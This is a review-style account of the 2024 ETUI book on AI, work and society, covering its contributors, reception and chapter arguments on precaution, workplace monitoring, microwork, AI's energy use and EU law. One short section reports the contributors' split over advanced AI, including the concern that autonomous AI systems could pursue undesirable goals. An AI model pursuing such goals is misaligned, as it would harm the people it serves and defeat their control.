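# The ETUI book "Artificial intelligence, labour and society" (2024)

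## What is the book, who wrote it, and how was it received?

*Artificial intelligence, labour and society*, edited by Aída Ponce Del Castillo (2024), is a collection of 20 chapters by 23 authors on how artificial intelligence affects work and society. The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research centre in Brussels, published it in March 2024, two months before the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act. The subjects range from the history of AI hype to collective bargaining in Spain, and most of the authors are academics in law or the social sciences. The ETUI works for the trade unions, which helps explain who is and isn't in the book.

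### The publisher and its money

The ETUI is the research and training centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), an umbrella body for national union confederations with some 45 million members in about 40 countries. The institute was founded in 1978, according to On Think Tanks in *European Trade Union Institute*, and took its present form in 2005, when it merged with a union college and a technical bureau. Between 60 and 70 people work there, in a research department and an education department that runs about 100 courses a year for union officials and workplace representatives.

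The institute calls itself independent, but it also takes the side of workers. *European Trade Union Institute*, a profile by the Brussels social-policy observatory OSE, describes the institute's expertise as placed "in the service of workers' interests at European level". The book is best read as scholarship gathered by the labour side.

The European Union co-funds the ETUI, according to the book's imprint page, which doesn't give the EU's share and carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The ETUI's parent confederation, the ETUC, is funded by fees from its member organisations, in proportion to their size, and by EU support for things like training and social dialogue meetings. In the first chapter of this partly EU-funded book, the editor considers what should happen if the EU's AI Act fails to protect people.

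### From a webinar series to a book

Ponce Del Castillo is a lawyer with a master's degree in bioethics. She works in the ETUI's Foresight Unit and earlier headed its health and safety unit. In the foreword, dated January 2024, she traces the book to an AI project that began in 2017, when the ETUI was starting courses for trade unionists. In parallel, she launched "AI Talks", monthly online conversations with academics. She collected the experts' contributions and shaped them into chapters.

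The old webinar notices show that several chapters came directly from talks by the same people on the same themes. Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, spoke in April 2022 on *In AI we trust. Power, illusion and control of predictive algorithms*, which became the title of chapter 4 almost word for word. Odile Chagny and Nicolas Blanc followed in June with *Social dialogue, the bottom-up governance of AI*, Antonio Casilli in October with *What is a "really ethical" AI?*, and María Luz Rodríguez Fernández in December with *Collective bargaining on algorithms, the Spanish experience*. Inga Ulnicane gave *The politics of purpose* in February 2023.

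Three of those five talks took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The authors had time to revise, but some of the book's ideas are clearly based on an earlier kind of AI, software that scores, predicts and sorts people.

Ponce Del Castillo intends the book for the general public and the labour movement, and expects the labour movement to benefit most. She mixes disciplines because the same person is a citizen, a worker and a consumer, and encounters AI in each role. She hopes that people who are well informed about the technology will have more say over it.

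### The chapters and their authors

The table shortens some titles and gives each author's field and post as they stood in the book's list of contributors.

| Part | Chapter | Authors, fields and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI in society | 1. The value of precaution and the need for human control | Aída Ponce Del Castillo, law and bioethics, ETUI |
| | 2. Navigating AI beyond hypes, horrors and hopes | Vassilis Galanos and James K. Stewart, science and technology studies, University of Edinburgh |
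| | 3. In Humans We Trust | Hamid R. Ekbia, information studies and public affairs, Syracuse University |
| | 4. In AI We Trust | Helga Nowotny, science and technology studies, emerita at ETH Zurich |
| 2. Global and environmental perspectives | 5. The politics of purpose | Inga Ulnicane, political science and policy research, University of Birmingham |
| | 6. An eco-political economy of AI | Benedetta Brevini, political economy of communications, New York University and University of Sydney |
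| | 7. "End-to-end" ethical AI | Antonio A. Casilli, sociology, Telecom Paris |
| 3. Technological perspectives | 8. Employee interest along the machine learning pipeline | Lukas Hondrich, AI engineer trained in neuroscience; Anne Mollen, communication studies, University of Münster |
| | 9. Measuring work is hard | Sandy J. J. Gould, human-centred computing, Cardiff University |
| | 10. Standardising AI | Natalia Giorgi, political science and public administration, ETUC |
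| 4. Legal perspectives | 11. Automated work and workers' rights | Mario Guglielmetti, public law, European Data Protection Supervisor |
| | 12. Automating employment | Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, commercial law, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
| | 13. Worker monitoring vs worker surveillance | Ponce Del Castillo; Michele Molè, doctoral candidate in law, University of Groningen |
| | 14. Affective computing at work | Frank Pasquale, law, Cornell |
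| 5. Labour perspectives | 15. AI for good work | Frank Pot, social innovation of work, emeritus at Radboud University |
| | 16. Social dialogue in France | Odile Chagny, economist, IRES research institute; Nicolas Blanc, national secretary of the union confederation CFE-CGC |
| | 17. Collective bargaining in Italy | Luciana Guaglianone, labour law, University of Brescia |
| | 18. Collective bargaining in Spain | María Luz Rodríguez Fernández, labour law, University of Castilla-La Mancha |
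| | 19. Union influence in Sweden | German Bender, industrial relations, chief analyst at the think tank Arena |
| | 20. AI systems, risks and working conditions | Vincent Mandinaud, sociology, the French working-conditions agency ANACT; Ponce Del Castillo |

The 23 contributors are less varied than the "diversity of geographical and cultural points of view" that Ponce Del Castillo promises in the foreword. Only three hold posts outside Europe: Ekbia and Pasquale in the United States, and Brevini in both New York and Sydney. No one works at an institution in central or eastern Europe. No one works at one in Africa, Asia or Latin America either, which is an awkward gap for a book with a chapter on the conditions of remote AI workers, who label images and check data for a few cents a task, many of them in countries such as India, Kenya and Madagascar.

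No author comes from an employer, an employers' association or a company that develops AI. Hondrich works as an AI engineer, but the contributors' list names no firm and gives participatory methods as the main research interest. Chagny, the only economist, began in forecasting and policy analysis and then spent years working for unions and workers' representatives, so no author's main work is estimating how AI affects jobs and wages.

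At least six of the authors have worked for unions or a trade-union body: Ponce Del Castillo, Giorgi, Blanc, Chagny, Bender (a decade at Sweden's two largest confederations) and Molè (a former ETUI trainee). Their experience should help with the subject of bargaining, where it is useful to have seen how an agreement is reached. It helps less with assessing what employers hope to gain from the software and whether they gain it.

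### Four terms the authors rely on

**Algorithmic management** is the use of software to do or support managers' tasks, such as hiring, allocating work, rating performance and dismissing workers. *All eyes on AI* (Ait Larbi, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a detailed definition from a 2022 ETUI policy brief by Ponce Del Castillo and a co-author. It covers systems that assign tasks, set pay task by task, monitor and steer workers, compare their speed with a predicted time, and punish them, for example by suspending an account. The definition is clearly modelled on delivery and ride-hailing apps. An Uber driver, for instance, may get different offers for the same journey from an algorithm the driver cannot inspect.

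The **AI Act** was still being negotiated while the book was being written, so most chapters treat it as a draft. EU institutions had been discussing it since 2021. Ait Larbi and colleagues recount that Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, a few weeks before Ponce Del Castillo signed her foreword. Final adoption came on 21 May 2024, after the book was out. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses outright, imposes heavy duties on a "high-risk" group that includes software for hiring and managing workers, requires transparency about systems such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone.

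**Social dialogue** covers negotiation, consultation and the exchange of information between employers and workers' representatives, sometimes with government. At EU level, it produced a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020, with a section on AI. Inside a company, it can be limited to a duty to consult. For example, a French employer who plans to bring in new technology must inform and consult the works council, which represents the staff, and pay for an expert if the council wants one, but can then go ahead even if the council objects.

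**Codetermination** gives workers a share in the decision itself. German works councils must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors workers' performance or behaviour, and Austrian councils have comparable powers. These are about the strongest such rights in Europe, but Ait Larbi and colleagues report that German companies often announce projects too late, or phase them in so smoothly that nobody notices the new technology.

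### Reception

English-language web searches turn up no independent review of the book. There may still be reviews in labour-law journals or in French, Italian, Spanish or German, and the searches do not measure how often scholars have cited individual chapters. Most of the mentions found come from people with a stake in the book.

Casilli (2024) announced the book on a personal site on 28 March, in a post titled *My Chapter in New ETUI Book "Artificial Intelligence, Labour and Society"*. Half of the post summarises Casilli's own chapter. The other half stays close to the publisher's description, including a reworded line about the end of the era when AI meant robots. A social-media account called remixtures then shared much the same text, so a reader could come across the book in three places and find the publisher's description, or something close to it, each time.

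The book's catalogue entries and online copies add little, and none of them shows that anyone used it. Policy Commons, an online repository, lists it under all 23 names, as Ponce Del Castillo, Galanos and colleagues (2024), with the publisher's abstract and a separate file for each chapter. Labourline, the ETUI's own documentation centre, files it under Ponce Del Castillo (2024). The Italian labour-studies body ADAPT keeps a copy of the full text on its website, which suggests some interest in it outside the institute.

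Unions and EU bodies would be the book's natural users, but there is little evidence that they have used it. *All eyes on AI* (September 2024) is a good test because it covers many of the same topics, including click work, energy use, algorithmic management and the AI Act. Ait Larbi and colleagues at the union consultancy Syndex wrote it for industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions. They quote the ETUI's 2022 policy brief and cite Casilli's 2024 book, *Waiting for Robots*, but do not cite *Artificial intelligence, labour and society*, although Syndex's Brussels office and the ETUI have the same street address.

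The ETUC's executive committee came closer to the book's wording six months later. *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) demands an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. It also appeals to the precautionary principle and to human-in-control, the two ideas on which Ponce Del Castillo builds her first chapter. The committee does not cite the book, however, and says it first demanded the directive in 2022. The similarity may instead come from colleagues having shared a movement and a building for years.

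The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups, took up the subject in January 2025. In the published key points of its opinion *Pro-worker AI*, the EESC calls for humans to stay in control of their interactions with machines, and for a new EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue when employers deploy AI. The key points do not mention the book, and the committee's list of related links, *For a pro-worker artificial intelligence*, includes the European Parliament and two EU agencies but no ETUI title. The full opinion may still refer to the book.

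The committee's employers, whose side of the argument no author in the book represents, voted against that opinion and tabled a counter-opinion. It lost by 112 votes to 136 with 11 abstentions, but its 43 per cent share shows that the view had substantial support in the committee. In *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*, the Bulgarian Industrial Association (BIA) set out the employers' case that the EU should use AI's full potential to raise productivity and well-being at work, and that existing law is enough for the purpose.

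The editor, Ponce Del Castillo, has had more visible attention than the book. The EU's training agency, the ETF, quotes her on the spread of algorithmic management beyond delivery and ride-hailing apps, and she writes for the magazine Social Europe against the Commission's plans to loosen data and AI rules. A Canadian business school invited her to lecture in February 2026 and borrowed the book's title for the event, but Babiera (2026), in *AI, Labour and Society Virtual Lecture*, introduced her as the editor of a different ETUI book, then forthcoming, on AI in higher education. The AI Talks continued the following month with *Contesting algorithmic workplace regimes in an era of flexible despotism* (2026), which she chaired.

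## What does the book say AI is, what does it cost, and who should control it?

In the first seven chapters, the contributors argue for controlling AI early, though they disagree about what needs controlling. Ponce Del Castillo starts from a problem of timing that David Collingridge set out in 1980. A government can change a technology's course cheaply early on, before it knows what harm the technology will do, but by the time it knows more, change is slow and expensive.

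Ordinary risk assessment doesn't solve this problem. Regulators estimate how much harm a given exposure does and keep exposure below an acceptable level, but for a new technology the numbers are missing, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Ponce Del Castillo therefore wants governance to begin before the evidence is available, under the principles of precaution and human-in-control. Human-in-control means that people take an active part in running an automated system and can overrule it.

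### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Ponce Del Castillo uses UNESCO's 2005 definition, under which authorities should act against a morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain. The definition covers threats to life and health, as well as harm imposed without adequate regard for the human rights of those affected, which includes many of the harms software can cause. The EU wrote the principle into its treaties in 1992 and applies it to chemicals and food. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, officials can invoke it only after they have identified potentially adverse effects, evaluated the available scientific data, and considered how uncertain the science is.

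Critics call the precautionary principle paralysing and unscientific, and say it promotes irrational fear. Ponce Del Castillo replies by citing two risk scholars. Terje Aven attributes much of the hostility to confusion about what the principle means. Sven Ove Hansson would limit its use. He would base decisions on the current state of science, exclude dangers of limited plausibility, and not use precaution to choose between competing top priorities.

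Those limits answer the charge of irrationality, but they give an employer or a regulator little guidance. Suppose a company wants to buy software that screens job applicants. Precaution might mean a ban, a trial period or an outside audit, and the chapter doesn't specify which. Ponce Del Castillo calls for detailed procedures but doesn't work them out. Hansson's third limit also has a serious drawback, because arguments about AI at work often set one priority against another, such as safety against jobs.

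### Which human is in control?

Human-in-control began in aviation. As automation took over more of the flying, pilots could lose authority to the machine without noticing, and in 1996 NASA published principles to prevent it. The main one is that pilots and air traffic controllers bear the responsibility and stay in command. Six more follow:

- People must be actively involved.
- They must be adequately informed.
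- They must be able to monitor the automation.
- The automation must be predictable.
- The automation must also monitor the people.
- Each intelligent part of the system, human or machine, must understand what the others intend.

Ponce Del Castillo describes four cases in which control went wrong, including ones about British school grades and French swimming pools. The clearest is Serbia's "social card" system of 2022, which pooled personal data on people who received or applied for benefits, including data about their former partners. An automated tool could cut or suspend a payment at once. Social workers could not amend the data or override the decision. They could click "urgent", "check" or "inform", and had three days to verify an urgent notice. According to the chapter, 34,686 people lost benefits because their recorded earnings were above the threshold. A rights group, the A11 Initiative,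 challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which had not ruled when the chapter was written.

The social workers had almost none of the things on the NASA list that a pilot has. The case is weaker as an argument for precaution, because nobody needed to settle a scientific uncertainty to see that a system with faulty records and no override would cut off the wrong people. The chapter also doesn't say how many of the 34,686 were entitled to the money.

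The aviation comparison is also flawed because a pilot commands the machine, whereas a warehouse worker may have their shifts set by software. Ponce Del Castillo lists without comment NASA's rule that automation should monitor people. This helps to catch pilots' errors, but most unions would see it as surveillance. She does insist that workers must be involved and not simply informed, and she compares their representatives to pilots, who are good at picking out signals from noise. But the slogan itself is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify which human should be in control, and a manager who approves every shift would qualify. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen adopted it in front of the trade unions in May 2023.

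Ekbia considers putting humans "back in the loop" almost a tautology, because they never left it. People design the systems, act on the output and live with the results. I think this is the better starting point because it makes the question about power between people.

### What the word "AI" covers

The Serbian system may have been little more than a large database with an income limit. Ponce Del Castillo says openly that her cases include "non-AI algorithms", and Galanos and Stewart explain why the boundary is so hard to draw. They find five uses of the term "AI":

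- a group of sciences that study thinking, partly by imitating it in machines
- the computing methods that come out of this work
- practical products that combine software, data and machines
- a rhetorical device for shaping markets and policy
- a concept for reflecting on what it is to be human

The fourth use is as old as the term. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, admitted on television in 1973 that he had needed a name "to get money for a summer study". Researchers also sometimes leave the term out. The first two papers on ImageNet, the 2009 image collection that helped start the current AI boom, did not mention AI, machine learning or neural networks.

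The definition of AI determines what a law covers. In 2019, an EU expert group described AI as both a scientific discipline and a set of systems, and included robotics. The Commission's 2021 draft law covered only software made with certain techniques. A vendor therefore has reason to market a product as AI but describe it to regulators as plain statistics.

Galanos and Stewart are less reliable on the technology. They present reinforcement learning as a mixture of learning from labelled and unlabelled data. Textbooks treat it as a separate method, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The chapter's description is closer to the way developers tune a chatbot with human ratings.

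### Rules, predictions and purposes

Ekbia gives a philosophical reason for keeping people in charge. The chapter uses the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between thin rules, which anyone can follow to the letter, and thick rules, which take judgement to apply. A recipe is thick when the cook has to decide whether the batter is ready. Immanuel Kant saw that judgement can't be turned into rules, because a rule for applying rules would need another rule to apply it, and so on. Ekbia puts computer algorithms at the thin extreme because they assume a regular world and uniform groups of people.

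The most entertaining evidence for this comes from old systems whose programmers wrote the rules by hand and left out common knowledge. One diagnosed measles in a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots, and another approved a car loan for a teenager who claimed twenty years in the same job. A current language model would catch both mistakes, and machine learning can also pick up exceptions that nobody wrote down. Ekbia answers that fine-grained statistics handle human differences no better than coarse ones, but offers no evidence, and concedes that judges rule differently at different times of day. The stronger point is about accountability, because when a learned model stops someone's benefits, neither the claimant nor the official can read the reasons.

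Nowotny worries that people who use predictive algorithms to gain control over the future lose some of that control when they follow the predictions. The algorithms extrapolate from past data, and people who believe a prediction can make it come true by acting on it.

This doesn't hold for every prediction. Nowotny also credits better hurricane forecasts with giving people more time to evacuate, and a hurricane doesn't react to its forecast. But predicting a job seeker's chances can change them. Austria's employment service planned to sort job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. If the lowest group had then received less help, the prediction would have helped to make itself come true. The service promised to look after that group and, by Nowotny's account, was fully transparent about the criteria. The public still found the scheme unjust, because people could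 see what the algorithm was for and objected to that, and the service had to withdraw it.

Ulnicane finds two purposes in governments' AI strategies. One is to win a global race in which one country's gain is another's loss, as in a 2019 US executive order on maintaining American leadership. The other is to tackle shared problems such as disease and climate change, where many countries can benefit. Governments tend to promise both in their policy papers without mentioning conflicts between them. Ulnicane suspects that talk of a race helps companies argue for lighter regulation, and that talk of shared problems oversells AI as a quick fix. The evidence is the wording of official documents, which shows how governments justify their spending but not where the money goes.

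The chapter also doesn't fully support the point the editor cites it for. Ponce Del Castillo cites it in support of inclusive governance that involves many groups. Ulnicane reports that policy documents call for this, but warns that well-funded interests have captured such forums before.

### What AI costs the environment

Brevini proposes defining AI as the physical machines and infrastructure that use huge amounts of energy. The chapter follows the supply chain from mining, through training models and running them in data centres, to the electronic waste that ends up in countries such as Kenya. Microsoft's water use rose by 34 per cent between 2021 and 2022, to nearly 1.7 billion gallons, an increase that Brevini links closely to AI research. AI companies also sell their services to oil and gas producers while promising to help solve the climate crisis.

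Many of the numbers, however, describe digital technology as a whole. The EU's forecast of a 3,500 per cent rise in lithium demand by 2050 is mainly about batteries. The book puts cloud computing's energy use between India's and Japan's, but in the next sentence it puts data centres' electricity use at 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a fraction of what either country consumes.

The 200 TWh figure comes from sources published in 2017 and 2018. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of global electricity demand. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025. Brevini was right that efficiency gains would not keep up with demand, but wrong to call them slow. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given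 AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Meanwhile, users have moved on to tasks such as video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

Brevini and Casilli both cite the same 2019 study on the carbon emissions from training a language model, but they report its finding differently. Brevini says training emits five times as much as an average American car does in its lifetime. Casilli says it emits nearly five times as much as a car does in a year, or 50 times as much as one person does in a lifetime.

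Brevini copied the comparison correctly. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) give 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 126,000 pounds for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. Casilli mixed up the time spans. An average person accounts for 11,023 pounds a year, so the total is about 57 times one person's annual emissions.

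Both chapters misstate what the number measures. Strubell and colleagues calculated it for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find a better one. Training the large version of the standard model once produced 192 pounds of CO2 equivalent, over 3,000 times less. The mistake is understandable, since their table lists the search under the heading "Training one model".

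The estimate for the search was itself far too high. Strubell and colleagues took the 979 million training steps that Google researchers had reported and assumed that each step belonged to a full-size model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explained that the search had used small stand-in tasks. After also accounting for Google's efficient chips and data centres, they calculated 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original figure. Even for an average organisation, the original energy estimate was 18.7 times too high. Most of these authors worked at Google and were defending a Google project, but they published the number of chips, the power draw and the running time, so anyone can redo the calculation.

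Strubell later co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which traces the confusion to a widely shared tweet that showed the table without the surrounding explanation. In April 2025, Strubell and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that nine still repeated the "five cars" claim about training a language model. They also point out that some newer models have far exceeded that figure.

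| What was measured | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large 2017 Transformer model once | 0.09 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The same search, recalculated | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Google's Gemma family | 1,248 | Luccioni and colleagues |
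| Meta's Llama 3 family | 11,390 | Luccioni and colleagues |

"Five cars" was much too high for the search it described, and it is much too low for the biggest models since.

Brevini proposes a carbon label that would cover a device's whole supply chain, and compulsory green certificates for data centres. Both depend on data that most companies don't publish. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84 per cent of May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. The industry's claims about AI's benefits are no better documented. The same researchers traced the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent to the Boston Consulting Group, which did not publish the underlying calculations.

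### The workers behind the data

Casilli also counts the human labour that AI requires. He criticises AI ethics charters, of which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch has listed 173. Almost all of them deal with whether the finished product is fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. Casilli compares this to judging a shoe company by how it treats its customers. A company that sells to everyone on equal terms still isn't ethical if it mistreats the people who make the shoes.

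Self-driving cars show how AI depends on human labour. Their software learns to recognise pedestrians from huge numbers of street photographs, in which people must first mark the pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights. Companies split this job into tiny tasks and hand them out online to a large workforce, a practice known as microwork. Microworkers also check the output of finished systems, and sometimes secretly do work that customers believe a machine is doing. Amazon named its platform for such tasks Mechanical Turk, after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a man hidden inside.

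The International Labour Organization's 2018 report put microworkers' average earnings at $3.31 an hour, counting the time they spend looking for tasks. In January 2023 the magazine *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling data for ChatGPT, though Casilli's chapter gives the lower figure as $1.34. Casilli says the ILO average is well below the minimum wage in most countries. That is true of rich countries but doubtful worldwide, since the legal minimum in India or Kenya is lower than $3.31. The case that microwork is poor work doesn't depend on this comparison, because platforms usually bind microworkers through terms of service like those of a phone app, give them no social protection, and pay them by the piece in competition with people everywhere.

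The work mostly flows from poorer countries to richer ones. Casilli maps it from Latin America to the United States and Europe, and from Africa to Europe and China, and notes that the routes resemble those of the minerals used in the hardware. The map is only indicative, because many of the flows have not been measured. The charters, by contrast, come mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan.

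Casilli proposes protecting remote workers' rights, including a right to refuse work on systems they consider unethical. He does not explain how workers who are paid by the task and easily replaced could afford to refuse. Ponce Del Castillo wonders whether people who supply data should share in the profits, perhaps through higher wages, and admits that the book does not address this directly.

### The split over advanced AI

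The book's contributors disagree about the risks of advanced AI but don't reply to each other. Casilli calls fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that rivals or surpasses human thinking, "unrealistic". Galanos and Stewart see little chance of superintelligent or sentient machines "within anyone's lifetime" and regard the subject as a distraction from present problems. Ponce Del Castillo, in a single sentence near the end of her chapter, cites a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others and writes that as AI systems become more autonomous, the risk of creating ones that pursue undesirable goals "becomes real".

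The version of precaution she defends leaves out dangers of limited plausibility, so her argument requires deciding whether Casilli or Bengio is right about AGI. The principle doesn't apply to AGI if Casilli is right, but if Bengio is right, AGI poses a grave harm that science can't yet rule out, which is exactly what the principle is for.

Galanos and Stewart support their doubts with what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that climbing a tree is progress towards the moon. It's a fair warning against extrapolating from early successes, but it doesn't show how far AI still has to go. They also treat superintelligence and sentience together, although a machine could pursue a harmful goal very competently without feeling anything.

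AI has since advanced faster than predicted in these chapters. In 2026 the IEA judged that AI's capabilities were improving quickly, and reported growing use for "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. This doesn't show that superintelligence is close, but Ponce Del Castillo gives greater autonomy as the reason to take the risk seriously, and "within anyone's lifetime" now looks far too confident.

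## How does the book think AI at work should be measured and regulated?

Chapters 9 to 14 discuss whether the software employers use to watch and direct staff measures anything useful, and what the law should do about it. They discuss the AI Act and other EU laws as drafts. The EU has since passed the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and new product-liability rules, dropped a planned directive on AI liability, and postponed the part of the AI Act that matters most at work.

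### Measuring what is easy to count

Gould imagines an employer whose staff, backed by their union, have taken it to an employment tribunal over excessive monitoring. The employer may have broken the law. Whether it measured what it wanted to know is a separate question of construct validity, meaning how well a measure captures what its users are interested in. For example, a bathroom scale measures weight well but is a poor measure of health.

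Productivity is hard to measure outside routine work. The consultant who brings in the most client income may be the best in the firm, or may have had a lucky year. Employers can buy monitoring software that appears to solve this problem. Time Doctor, with 250,000 users, records screens and sends "distraction alerts". Hubstaff, with nearly 600,000, logs the time people spend in each application and takes screenshots. Such tools record what a computer can easily track, like which window is open, for how long, and how far the mouse has moved. The resulting rankings show how active employees were on their laptops, not how good their work was.

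At the tribunal, the employer would have to explain why it collected these data, even though the supplier chose them. Some products also interpret the data for the employer. Microsoft's Productivity Score, for example, used emails, instant messages and meetings to compare a group's "teamwork" with that of its peers. Gould also warns that firms can start to organise work around such a score and spend money on raising a number that never measured productivity.

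Explainable AI, software that gives reasons for its output in terms people can follow, doesn't give the employer an adequate defence, because the explanation covers only the data the system received. It might correctly show that one team scored badly because it answered messages slowly, but the tribunal still wouldn't know whether quick answers matter in that job, or whether the team was slow because it was busy with customers.

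In software development, activity can increase much more than results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. A manager who measured productivity by the amount of code written could therefore greatly overestimate the gain in released software.

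Gould argues from principle and doesn't compare any product's scores with a firm's results. Today's language models can read a report or a piece of code instead of counting keystrokes, which weakens the point about what computers can measure, although somebody still has to check that the model's grades match what the firm values. Gould accepts that the measures are often decent for routine work. Items shelved per hour, for example, is a fair measure of a warehouse worker's output. The objection to tracking it is that the pace may exhaust people or the tracking may invade their privacy, which better measurement wouldn't fix.

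### The AI Act as product law

The EU wrote the AI Act as a product law, like its rules for machinery and medical devices. Giorgi explains that a company selling recruitment software, for example, must meet requirements such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from three private bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If the company follows the standards, the law presumes that it complies. For workplace software, the company can check its own compliance, without an outside auditor, and then attach the CE mark.

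A lot therefore depends on who writes the standards. Large companies dominate the drafting because they have the experts and a commercial interest in the result. The ETUC, where Giorgi works, has access to the technical committees but can't vote, because only national delegations can. Europe can also adopt international standards, whose drafters have no duty to follow EU law or involve unions. Some of the choices are political, such as how much bias is acceptable in a system. Guglielmetti cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who wants the Act itself to specify this because a private committee shouldn't decide it.

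Giorgi wants unions to take part in drafting the standards and to be consulted before Europe adopts international ones. I doubt that unions would achieve much without a vote, against companies that can send far more experts. Giorgi also concedes that standards deal with how developers design a system, and that the danger to workers often comes from how an employer uses it. Guglielmetti gives the example of software that sets pay by demand or by bidding. It could carry the CE mark and still set pay below the minimum wage, because certification doesn't check compliance with labour law.

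The EU has since postponed parts of the Act, partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* highlights the Act's grace period, under which private employers' existing systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Some hiring software could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

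Guglielmetti welcomed two amendments that Parliament proposed in 2023. One, which made it into the final Act, lets member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. The other would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system. Pape (2026) points out in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the final Act only requires employers to inform workers and ensure human oversight.

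### Who should police the platforms?

The Platform Work Directive is a labour law that covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The EU has about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Guglielmetti is mainly concerned with which authority should enforce the directive.

If an app suspends a courier, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the courier ask for the personal data behind the decision and, if software alone made it, demand that a human review it. But a data-protection authority can't rule on whether the courier's hours were legal or the pay was high enough, and it can't reopen the account on employment grounds. Those are matters for labour authorities. Guglielmetti wants the two to supervise platforms together and warns against giving data-protection authorities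 sole charge. This is persuasive coming from an official of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who might have been expected to want more power for those authorities. The proposal leaves open which authority should act first and whose view prevails when they disagree.

The final directive, adopted in October 2024, doesn't fully settle this either. Data-protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms as far as they concern data protection, and must cooperate with other authorities where relevant. The directive's substantive rules are stronger. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and a human must take any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can also get information about automated systems, ask for human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine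 gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems every two years, although Parliament had wanted annual evaluations.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and only four did, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About half of the 24 countries that had not yet acted were still debating legislation.

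### Who pays when the software is wrong?

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell distinguishes automated workplace systems that make decisions about workers from those that do or support the work itself, and output that feeds into a later decision from output that takes effect directly.

| | Output feeds a later decision | Output takes effect directly |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about workers | A reliability score that a manager consults before a dismissal | A system that rules an employee ineligible for promotion |
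| The work itself | A forecast that a worker uses to plan maintenance | A robot that moves stock |

The rows matter because they involve different harms, such as discrimination from a bad score or a broken arm from a bad robot. The division between the columns is less clear. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. Having a manager approve whatever the software suggests may therefore not exempt an employer from the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

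Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell proposes treating an automated decision as the employer's own, so that the employer can't blame the developer or the company that supplied the data. If a collective agreement promises part-timers equal treatment and the software favours full-timers when it assigns deliveries, the employer has broken the agreement. This would rule out the excuse that Gould's employer was tempted to make at the tribunal.

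Compensation for damage is more complicated. In the chapter's main example, a machine in a smart warehouse starts moving at random and injures two workers. The machine was defective, but their employer had also skimped on maintenance. The workers could claim against the manufacturer under product-liability law, without having to prove fault, and against their employer under national law. Both claims can be difficult for workers who must prove what went wrong without access to the software.

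The Commission proposed two directives in 2022 to make liability claims easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement.

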